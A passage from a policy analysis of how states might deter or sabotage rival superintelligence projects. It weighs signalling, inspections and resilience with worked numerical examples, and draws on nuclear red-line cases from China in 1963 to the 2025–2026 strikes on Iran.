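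Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can deter a state even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the state only has to expect its project to fail. But they also say that early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. Sabotage can't send that signal if it looks like a technical fault, and the rival can't know whose line to respect if it doesn't know who attacked it.

The third strategy is to give the other side less reason to attack. Mueller mentions joint AI development, greater transparency and even leaving AI facilities open to attack. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Promised benefits work best if they continue only as long as both sides behave well. Evidence that the bolder state can control its systems would probably do the most to reassure a cautious state that fears loss of control, but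 providing it could expose the secrets that concern Vaynman and Volpe.

A state can't make itself both as protected and as vulnerable as possible. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily choose vulnerability, because its AI industry is large and mostly privately owned, with many duplicate parts. This is consistent with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that individual projects are vulnerable, because an attacker might be able to stop the largest American training run and still leave the country able to start another.

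*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

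Like Mazarr's advice to disperse and defend AI infrastructure, this would reduce the fear of domination, but it would also protect a project that the cautious state feared for safety reasons. That state would then have to rely on persuasion or an agreement.

### Evidence from tabletop exercises

No state has openly tried to stop a rival's superintelligence project, so some researchers use games in which people play governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represent states such as the United States and China, or companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop radically transformative AI.

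Spying and cyberattacks were widespread, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Players often divided into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, deception was common.

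These observations support the critics' view that sabotage causes delay, and they suggest that people will at least consider using force. But they come from a structured elicitation of the game's three lead facilitators, who were looking back over almost four years of play. The rules and the facilitators' judgement also affect how much damage an attack does, so a game can't show whether a real attack would succeed. All the games were played before *Superintelligence Strategy* was published, so none tested MAIM as that paper describes it. The players who used force did so because they were losing, a motive closer to the fear of domination than to a sincere disagreement about safety.

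MIRI's David Abecassis has seen a similar pattern in tabletop exercises. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, though more slowly. He had not yet seen development halt, even after unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes, though he acknowledges that his sample is limited.

RAND has run a larger series of exercises, though with a narrower purpose. Girven reports 52 sessions, each using one of nine crisis scenarios, and more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours a session, that is an average of at least 13 players. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion and that each scenario presents a crisis for American security or the economy. This format can show how people in Washington might interpret signs of a rival's breakthrough. It is less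 suited to finding out whether Beijing would stop after an attack, because the players are not there to make Beijing's decisions.

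## Whether the cautious state would act, and how it could prove its motive

In the worked example, attacking means a loss of 15 for the cautious state. If its rival has nuclear weapons, much of that loss comes from the risk of war. Suppose that 5 covers the certain losses, such as lost trade and sabotage in return, and that the other 10 is a 10% chance of a nuclear war, which would be as bad as losing control of AI (a loss of 100). An attack on a project heading for level 3 that works 90% of the time reduces the expected loss by 18, so the cautious state would attack if the chance of war were below 13%. If it thought a war would be only half as bad as losing control of AI, perhaps because more people would survive, it would accept a chance of up to 26%.

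Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war to within a few percentage points. The bolder state can also raise the cautious state's estimate by looking ready to retaliate, so the cautious state's resolve depends partly on its rival's.

### Retaliation and the risk of nuclear war

James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI will leave nuclear powers as vulnerable to each other as they are now. An attacker hoping to avoid retaliation would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores of weapons at the same time. Even perfect missile defences might not protect it, because a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear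 weapons.

If Fearon is right, the bolder state will be able to retaliate, which makes attacking it dangerous. The cautious state will also keep its own deterrent, however far behind it falls in AI, so it has less reason to fear domination. That removes one of its motives for attacking, which in the earlier example raises the success rate needed to justify an attack from 50% back to 75%. Fearon takes no position on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument does not affect the fear of loss of control.

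He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of war prevails. Before nuclear weapons, crises were more like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. In a nuclear crisis, how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much as its conventional strength.

That could favour a frightened state. If either side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, the cautious state would accept a risk of up to 20% to prevent level 3, while the bolder state would accept only 5% to reach it. If the bolder state expected to lose another 6.75 through further demands after halting, it would accept nearly 12%. It would accept more risk than the cautious state only if it expected to lose more than 15 through those demands, or if the dispute came to involve more than AI. Missile strikes on its territory would probably widen the dispute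 in this way, so the cautious state may have a stronger bargaining position before it attacks than afterwards.

### How likely leaders are to attack

The RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three ways in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same findings.

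The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables behind this judgement: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first.

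These variables describe a struggle for power, so the paper is weaker evidence about a state that mainly fears an accident. It is more relevant to how the bolder state will interpret a threat. If preventive attacks are more likely to come from a leader protecting its monopoly, the bolder state has good reason to suspect that its rival has the same motive.

A state that fears domination may also have better options than attacking. In the same collection, Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach advanced AI first, steal what research it could, and rely on using the technology more effectively. That would not help a state that feared loss of control over AI, because copying a dangerous system would create a second one.

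Delaney expects a state to be more willing to use cyberattacks than missiles, because states already carry out cyberattacks on each other, while a missile strike on another country's civilian AI projects would be a radical departure. He adds that strategic thinking can change quickly, as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. A war over Taiwan, he says, could make such strikes seem less outlandish. Mazarr is more sceptical and thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

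In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the milder options may disappear. AI developers will probably improve their security as the stakes rise, and may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. If covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced system there.

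Losing covert options would also abruptly raise the level of risk at which the cautious state would act. A covert operation that costs 1 and works 60% of the time is worthwhile against any project with more than about a 1.7% chance of ending in catastrophe. For a missile strike with the cost and success rate assumed earlier, the threshold is about 17%. A cautious state that had relied on sabotage would have to tolerate projects it used to disrupt, or risk war over them.

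Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not conclude that states should reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater. They also warn that rivals threatening each other's projects might design AI systems to overpower an adversary, which could encourage the systems to seek power in general and should worry a state afraid of losing control. But a slower race would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

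### Whether caution about AI means caution about war

A government may stop early because it thinks AI is unusually dangerous, or because it avoids large risks of every kind. The bolder state should find threats from the first kind of government more credible.

The difference appears if governments give extra weight to disasters. In the table, each further level is still worth 10, and a loss of control or a nuclear war counts as a loss of 100 before any extra weighting. An attack succeeds 90% of the time, always brings a loss of 5, and carries a 10% chance of war.

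| How the government weighs disasters | Stops its own project when the risk exceeds | Attacks a rival's project when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 10% | 17% |
| Loss of control counts double | 5% | 8% |
| Loss of control and war both count double | 5% | 14% |
| Loss of control and war both count four times | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| War counts double | 10% | 28% |

A special fear of AI halves both the risk at which the government stops its own work and the risk at which it attacks a rival's project. General caution also makes it stop its own work much sooner, but has less effect on its willingness to attack. No amount of general caution will make it attack a project with less than about an 11% chance of ending in catastrophe, because the attack would increase the risk of war by more than it reduced the risk of catastrophe.

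A generally cautious government may therefore still carry out a threat against a project it considers very dangerous. Its threat is weakest against projects just above its own danger threshold. If it counted disasters four times as heavily, it would refuse to take a 5% risk itself but would not attack a rival that took one. The argument that the lower danger threshold limits both states depends on the threat working in exactly this range.

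The last row may be the most realistic. A war would follow soon after the government's own decision, while a loss of control would be a rival's fault and might never happen. Mueller also observes that leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war.

A cautious state could make its threat more believable by pointing to past occasions when it used force against a distant danger. But the same record would make it look aggressive and strengthen the suspicion that it wanted to contain its rival.

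### Signals that cost an insincere state more

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States, if it were about to gain overwhelming power from AI, could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack. A cautious state has the less demanding task of convincing its rival that it will be left alone once it halts.

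An expensive gesture may prove little about a state's motive. Patell and Guest explain that a state planning to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained state does, so it would spend at least as much to look harmless. The same weakness applies to any cost that a state bears regardless of what it does later.

The cautious state may be in a better position. It expects to lose 20 if its rival reaches level 3, so it would accept a loss of up to 20 to make a gesture that was certain to secure a halt. An insincere state that expected to gain only 10 from the halt would accept a loss of no more than 10, so a gesture that meant a loss of 15 would distinguish the two. If the insincere state expected to gain 30, it would be willing to make the same gesture, which would no longer distinguish them.

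Halting its own AI projects at the line it wants its rival to respect is a better signal, because an insincere state gives up more by stopping than a sincere one does. A state that really puts the risk of level 3 at 20% expects to lose 10 by going there, so it gives up nothing by stopping. A state that privately agrees with its rival that the risk is 5% gives up an expected gain of 5, along with any advantage over the rival.

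Leave the threat itself aside and suppose again that the bolder state starts with a 30% belief that its rival is sincere. It thinks a sincere state would halt first with a chance of 0.8 and an insincere one with a chance of 0.1. If its rival then halts, the odds that the rival is sincere become

h/(1 − h) = (0.3/0.7) × (0.8/0.1) ≈ 3.4,

which means that h, its belief in sincerity, is about 77%. The extra damage needed to make the bolder state halt falls to about 2.8, compared with about 7.25 in the earlier example.

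If the cautious state demands that its rival stop but continues its own work, that is also evidence about its motive. h falls from 30% to about 9%, and the damage needed rises to about 9.6. A well-worded threat might not be enough to repair the lost credibility.

Halting first can also make the threat more believable. Delaney thinks a state worried enough to attack would probably also be willing to limit its own AI development in return for a slowdown by its rival. If, before the halt, the bolder state saw a 50% chance of attack and a one-in-three chance that its rival was sincere, the damage needed to stop it would be about 19. If the halt raised those estimates to 80% and 77%, the damage needed would fall to about 4.6. Halting first therefore partly avoids Pauly's assurance dilemma, in which making a threat more believable makes the accompanying promise less believable. But a halt might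 also persuade the bolder state that its rival is cautious about everything, including war, which could lower its estimate of the chance of attack.

The halt must also be a real sacrifice for an insincere state. If the cautious state is at 30 and promises to stop at 40, it gives up nothing yet. If an insincere state would make the same promise with probability 0.7, h rises only to about 33%.

Halting is fairly easy to reverse, because the state keeps its data centres, staff and existing models. This limits what a sincere state loses if its rival keeps going, although it would still have lost time. It also makes a halt easier to fake. If an insincere state had a 0.4 chance of halting because it expected to restart once its rival had stopped, h would rise only to 46% and the damage needed would be about 5.9.

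### Inspections, evidence, benefits and restrictions

The next table compares other signals with a halt, assuming that the cautious state sends only one of them. The chances are illustrative.

| Signal | Chance from a sincere state | Chance from an insincere state | Resulting belief in sincerity | Damage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting its own projects | 0.8 | 0.1 | 77% | 2.8 |
| Opening them to inspection | 0.6 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.2 |
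| Lifting unrelated restrictions | 0.4 | 0.1 | 63% | 4.2 |
| Sharing benefits | 0.5 | 0.2 | 52% | 5.3 |
| Sharing evidence of danger | 0.9 | 0.5 | 44% | 6.1 |

An action's strength as evidence of sincerity depends only on how many times more likely a sincere state is to take it than an insincere one. Many sincere states might refuse to lift unrelated restrictions, but lifting them is as informative as opening projects to inspection because so few insincere states would do it.

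Inspections mainly make a halt harder to fake. Rivals would want to know that the visible systems were below the line and that there were no hidden ones. Patell and Guest think ruling out secret data centres might require tracking much of a country's computing power. The host can expel inspectors but can't take back the technical secrets they have learned or the locations they have seen. A halt followed by inspections would raise h to about 93% and reduce the damage needed to about 1.2, as long as a state that had faked the halt was no more likely to fake cooperation with inspectors.

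A state gives up little by sharing evidence of danger unless the evidence also shows how to build a dangerous system. It can't take the evidence back once it has shared it. An insincere state could share only its most alarming results, so the most useful evidence would be tests that the bolder state could repeat on its own models. Such tests might also change the bolder state's opinion of the danger. If they raised its estimate of the risk at level 3 from 5% to 10%, it would no longer expect to gain by going there and would have a reason to halt even if it still distrusted its rival.

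The cautious state could share benefits such as medical discoveries, safety techniques or access to AI systems below the line. This would make its rival richer and perhaps stronger, which a state that wanted containment would dislike much more than one that feared an accident. Benefits also make halting more attractive. With h at 33%, a benefit worth 4 that continues only during the halt, as Mueller recommends, would lower the damage needed from 7.25 to 3.25, even if it did nothing to change the bolder state's suspicions. The cautious state could stop providing benefits but would not recover those it had already provided.

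A cautious state could offer some evidence of its motive by lifting restrictions unrelated to AI safety, such as tariffs on ordinary goods. These restrictions are useful to a state that wants to hold its rival down. A state that fears only losing control of AI can give them up more easily, although it would lose bargaining power in other disputes and might face opposition from domestic industries. It could usually reimpose them later. Lifting controls on advanced chips would be a poor test of sincerity, because a state that really feared losing control would also want to keep those chips from a rival that was still developing advanced AI.

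Patell and Guest note that new American rules for AI-derived weapons might reassure rivals, but might also suggest that such weapons were close. A public warning or sudden halt at 40 could likewise lead a bolder state to infer that its rival had found something powerful just beyond that point.

### Making the promise costly to break

The cautious state could also arrange to suffer a penalty if it broke its promise. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state would gain V by exploiting its advantage but lose m to the penalty, so it keeps its promise if m is at least as large as V. The penalty gives even an aggressive state a reason to keep its promise, but does not show whether the state is aggressive.

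In the worked example, suppose an insincere state would gain 10 by making further demands after a halt. If it were certain to lose 12 for making them, it would not make them. Then just 0.5 of extra damage would be enough to make the bolder state halt, even if that state still thought there was a 70% chance that its rival wanted containment. If the penalty had only an even chance of being applied, it would have to be at least 20 to deter the demands.

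Leaders who break a public promise may lose their reputation, which is a weak version of this penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

They also consider placing valuable assets with a third party. A state could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. The state might try to recover the chips by force, although the host could destroy them first. The parties would have to agree on how many chips to hand over and what counted as a violation.

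In the case Patell and Guest study, an asset that is valuable today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. This matters less if both states stop at the same level, since neither gains such power. The penalty could even be to let the bolder state resume work as soon as its rival made a further demand. A cautious state would dislike that penalty because it fears level 3, and an insincere state would dislike it because its rival would be advancing again.

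Leaders can change their minds, and elections can replace them. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, talking regularly to rivals, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. American law normally requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but exceptions could keep most members uninformed indefinitely. Removing those exceptions might reassure a rival that feared secret sabotage even after it complied. But it would also make it harder for the United States to secretly sabotage a rival that had not complied, which would weaken the threat.

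*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also mentions that AI might greatly improve lie detection, which could give states more confidence in the leaders who sign a treaty. But even a perfect test would show only what those leaders intended when they took it.

Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and use it aggressively. They are more hopeful about a rival that doubts whether such power is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, or whether the United States would abuse it. If a rival gave each of these a 50% chance, the overall danger would be 12.5%. Reducing the chance of abuse to 20% would reduce the overall danger to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack.

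### Restraint and resilience without a threat to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China give up the threat altogether and formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Under this strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, they would also cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on AI programmes and keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind.

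The central element is resilience, which means protecting AI projects from attack and preparing society for the harm that AI could cause. It includes stronger cybersecurity, better protection for infrastructure, disaster recovery plans and work on controlling AI systems. Mazarr expects serious but separate dangers to accumulate as AI improves, and he doesn't think attacks on a rival's data centres would remove them. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side could retaliate after an attack, and that a standing threat to strike first would reverse that logic.

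Resilience could bring the two danger thresholds closer by raising the lower one. If preparation reduced the cautious state's loss in a catastrophe from 100 to 40, its expected loss from level 3 would fall from 20 to 8. An attack that meant a loss of 15 would no longer be worthwhile, and the cautious state would itself expect to gain 2 by going to level 3. But if the first serious loss of control were permanent, preparation might reduce the damage very little. The cautious state would then have given up its threat to attack and still face most of the danger.

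Hendrycks and Khoja think states would not keep to a policy of restraint. They expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so they would rather turn that impulse into a stable system of deterrence. They also say that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately.

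The worked example supports Hendrycks and Khoja on the narrower question of which threshold binds. If the cautious state offers only a promise not to attack, the bolder state can go to level 3 and gain 5, however much it trusts its rival. Mazarr's policy might prevent a war, but it would leave the binding line at the higher danger threshold unless resilience or new evidence changed one side's judgement.

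States could enforce a danger threshold without sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest agreements backed by verification and severe economic sanctions, so that a state would lose more by breaking the rules than by following them. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would allow a coalition to threaten security measures in extreme cases, but only against a state that had violated well-defined safety standards. If those standards also applied to the coalition's members, the bolder state would find it harder to dismiss them as containment.

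The cautious state could also offer its rival benefits in return for stopping. With h at 77%, the bolder state would halt without any threat of attack if it received continuing benefits worth more than about 7.3. That would cover the gain of 5 it would give up and the 2.3 it would expect to lose through further demands. At the original level of suspicion, the benefits would have to be worth more than about 11.75. The cautious state expects to lose 17 even if it attacks, so providing either amount would be better for it than attacking.

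But paying would give the bolder state a reason to exaggerate how much it wants level 3, and it might ask for more every year. Some governments would also find it politically impossible to pay a rival for not building something. And the cautious state would still have to detect a crossing to know when to stop paying.

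## Whose red line prevailed in nuclear disputes

Governments have disagreed since the 1940s about how close another country may come to building a nuclear bomb, and the most worried have sometimes used force. These disputes are the closest precedent for one state trying to enforce a stricter limit than others accepted. The threatening state usually had its own nuclear weapons, so it was cautious only about other countries' programmes. It still had to find the programme, decide whether to attack, and convince the target that it would be safe if it complied.

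### China's bomb

In January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser told the head of the CIA that Cuba and China's nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the debate that followed. According to a summary from the National Security Archive (2001), the research group where Burr and Richelson worked, the options included bombing and covert paramilitary raids, and American officials discussed preventive military action with Taiwan's government.

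In July 1963 Kennedy also asked Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, although he had already fallen out with Beijing. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

Some American officials were calmer than the president. A State Department study of October 1963 concluded that China would value the bomb mainly as a deterrent against attack on its own territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts that the study predicted China would keep probing its borders and supporting revolutions much as before, and that it recommended no change of policy. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test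 a bomb than attack it without provocation. They remained open to joint action with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador told them his government took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

The less worried view therefore prevailed inside Washington before any threat had reached Beijing. In the worked example's terms, officials lowered their estimate of the expected loss until an attack no longer seemed worthwhile. A strike would also have been risky because American intelligence was unreliable. Burr and Richelson describe a huge intelligence effort, yet analysts wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium instead of uranium. As late as August 1964, they thought a test unlikely before the end of the year.

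In 1969, during border fighting with China, the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. The Nixon administration opposed the idea. China agreed to reopen border talks but kept its bombs. The argument that the lower danger threshold becomes binding depends on a frightened state being able to act without anyone's consent. The United States in 1963 and the Soviet Union in 1969 could have done so, but each asked for the other's position first and got a discouraging answer.

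### Osirak

Israel acted alone on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Israeli leaders feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid, describes how they tried to delay the project through diplomatic pressure while the air force prepared to bomb the reactor.

Israel enforced its red line at the Osirak reactor, but perhaps not in Iraq as a whole. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed, though it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

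Part of her case is that Israel overestimated Iraq's nuclear effort in 1981. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her finding that the effort was drifting, with political support that was "inconsistent at best", and that the reactor was poorly suited to a weapons programme. France could have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had tried to misuse the reactor.

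Whether the raid succeeded depends partly on how far ahead one looks. Suppose that Iraq, left alone, had a 30% chance of making a serious attempt to build a bomb, which would have taken eight years, and that the raid made an attempt certain but stretched it to twelve. The raid would then have cut the chance of an Iraqi bomb within ten years from 30% to zero, but raised the chance within fifteen years from 30% to 100%. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the real programme, so no one learned how it would have ended. Inspectors afterwards found large uranium-enrichment projects in Iraq that foreign intelligence services had mostly missed.

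### Syria

In 2007 Israel found what it believed was a nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert, built with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts agreed that it was a reactor but had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead, so they had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush preferred diplomacy, and Israel destroyed the building itself on 6 September.

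Both governments had seen much the same evidence, and the one that needed less evidence to act decided the outcome. This is the clearest case of the less tolerant government's red line prevailing. Syria is not known to have tried again.

Israel had not threatened Syria over the reactor, so the attack was brute force rather than coercion. Israel said nothing in public afterwards, which let President Bashar al-Assad deny losing a reactor and avoid having to retaliate. The silence may have helped keep the peace, but other countries learn little about where the line is from an attack that neither side admits to. Syria also had only one reactor and was in a civil war within four years, so its failure to rebuild may owe little to fear of another raid.

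### Iraq in 2003 and the suspicion of a pretext

By 2003 the United States had become less tolerant of Iraqi weapons than any other state. The Bush administration said that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear programme and threatened war unless he disarmed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, returned to Iraq in November 2002 and by March 2003 had found no sign of a revived programme. France, Russia and Germany wanted to give them more time. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

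Critics called the weapons claim a pretext, noting that Saddam's removal had been official American policy since 1998. Defenders of the war called it an honest mistake. Either explanation gives a state less reason to obey a threat, because Iraq could not give up a programme it no longer had. It could have cooperated more fully with inspectors, but it could not be confident that this would prevent an invasion. North Korea's government said in April 2003 that disarming through inspections leads to war instead of preventing it.

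In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon, but a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The two governments instead agreed to freeze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

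### Libya's bargain

Libya gave up its nuclear programme without any attack on it. Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that he would surrender his nuclear equipment and chemical weapons, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. He had wanted to escape sanctions since the 1990s, so the invasion of Iraq may have hurried his decision rather than caused it. Western governments kept their side of the deal at first, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

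In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked a popular uprising. NATO bombed them under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. The intervention had nothing to do with his old nuclear programme, and most of the leaders who ordered it had not made the bargain. But Libya shows that an assurance can fail even if the people who gave it were sincere, and that disarming to settle one dispute leaves a target with less protection in the next.

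North Korea's foreign ministry said in 2011 that the bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's concessions with his own refusal to make any. Both governments had an interest in saying these things, but Pauly's work on assurance would also lead one to expect such reactions.

### Iran from 2012 to the 2025 strikes

For most of the past two decades, Israel was less tolerant of Iran's nuclear programme than Washington was. In September 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough 20% enriched uranium for one bomb after further enrichment, an amount analysts put at roughly 240 kg. President Barack Obama promised to keep Iran from getting a weapon but would not commit to attacking over a stockpile.

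Iran kept its stock of 20% uranium gas below 200 kg by converting much of the material into a form used in reactor fuel. This may be the best evidence that a nuclear red line influenced its target, although Iran had begun the conversion before the speech. Iran also installed thousands more centrifuges over the next year, which would have let it cross the line faster if it had decided to. Like the ban on intelligence recursion discussed earlier, the line seems to have affected how the capability was developed more than how advanced it became.

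A negotiated limit replaced Netanyahu's in 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years and to accept intrusive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Obama's threat of force alone could not have imposed a limit that low, but Netanyahu opposed the deal because it let Iran keep enriching at all. In 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying.

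Iran's responses to sabotage support the view that attacks can speed a programme up. After assassins killed its most prominent nuclear scientist in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% again. After an explosion damaged the Natanz enrichment plant the following April, Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons designers prefer. Iran was also trying to gain bargaining power against the sanctions, so it might eventually have taken these steps without the sabotage.

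By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of 60% uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had decided to build one. The Trump administration was demanding an end to all enrichment, and the next round of talks was two days away when Israel attacked on 13 June. The United States joined the attack on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites. Israel had acted on its own stricter red line, and its more powerful ally then adopted it.

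The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An early American military assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it could be up to two years. The bombing also prevented inspectors from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, as they had planned, the day after Iran told the IAEA about it.

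### Iran after the strikes

Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran has since admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the sites Israel and the United States bombed.

US demands soon went beyond nuclear material. According to *The Deadlock Surrounding Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), an analysis from the Israeli research institute INSS, by December 2025 the United States would return to talks only if Iran stopped enriching uranium, stopped arming its allies in the region and accepted limits on its missiles. This resembles the earlier model's case where further demands follow a successful attack. An Iranian leader who had expected these demands had less reason to give way on enrichment.

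Before the next war, Iran made an offer that included diluting its 60% enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. The White House wanted Iran to stop enriching, dismantle its facilities and ship its enriched uranium gas abroad. The Association, which campaigns for negotiated arms control, did not think the offer was restrictive enough to prevent a bomb but saw some flexibility in it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei. Trump said a main reason was to prevent an Iranian bomb, but the stated aims also included changing the regime, which made it harder for Iran to believe that giving up enrichment would have been enough.

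Iran was far weaker than its attackers but still did them great harm. It attacked American allies with missiles and drones and closed the Strait of Hormuz, causing the largest disruption to the oil supply on record. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that under its terms Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. The two governments left the rest of the nuclear dispute to later talks. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and in October both sides were threatening to escalate.

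By December 2026 the talks had stalled. Trump had said the United States did not need a deal and that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". But according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), escalation is unlikely because both American parties would probably resist it. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for Republican losses in the November midterm elections. A democracy that has enforced a red line once may therefore find it harder to enforce one again.

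Iran has no bomb, so force has kept it below the level that Washington and Israel fear most, but it has not accepted their line. The state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026) reported that on 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3% ceiling on enrichment, saying that no binding treaty sets one. Iran also still has nuclear material. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and in November the agency noted regular traffic near tunnels where Iran is thought to store its most enriched uranium.

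The strikes seem to have made a bomb more attractive to some Iranians. Debate in Tehran about building one and talk of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty are both growing, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian still denies that Iran wants nuclear weapons. The same article criticises the United States for agreeing to supply Saudi Arabia with nuclear technology without the intrusive inspections it demands of Iran. Iran has always refused to be singled out, and a state that applies its safety rules only to an enemy gives that enemy reason to describe them as an attempt to contain it.

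### When states attack nuclear programmes

These are some of the best-known cases, so they could be unrepresentative. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examined every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts only a little over a dozen such cases since 1941.

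Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack, or consider it, if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had conflicting foreign policies. They would accept serious consequences to stop a country that they thought might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive.

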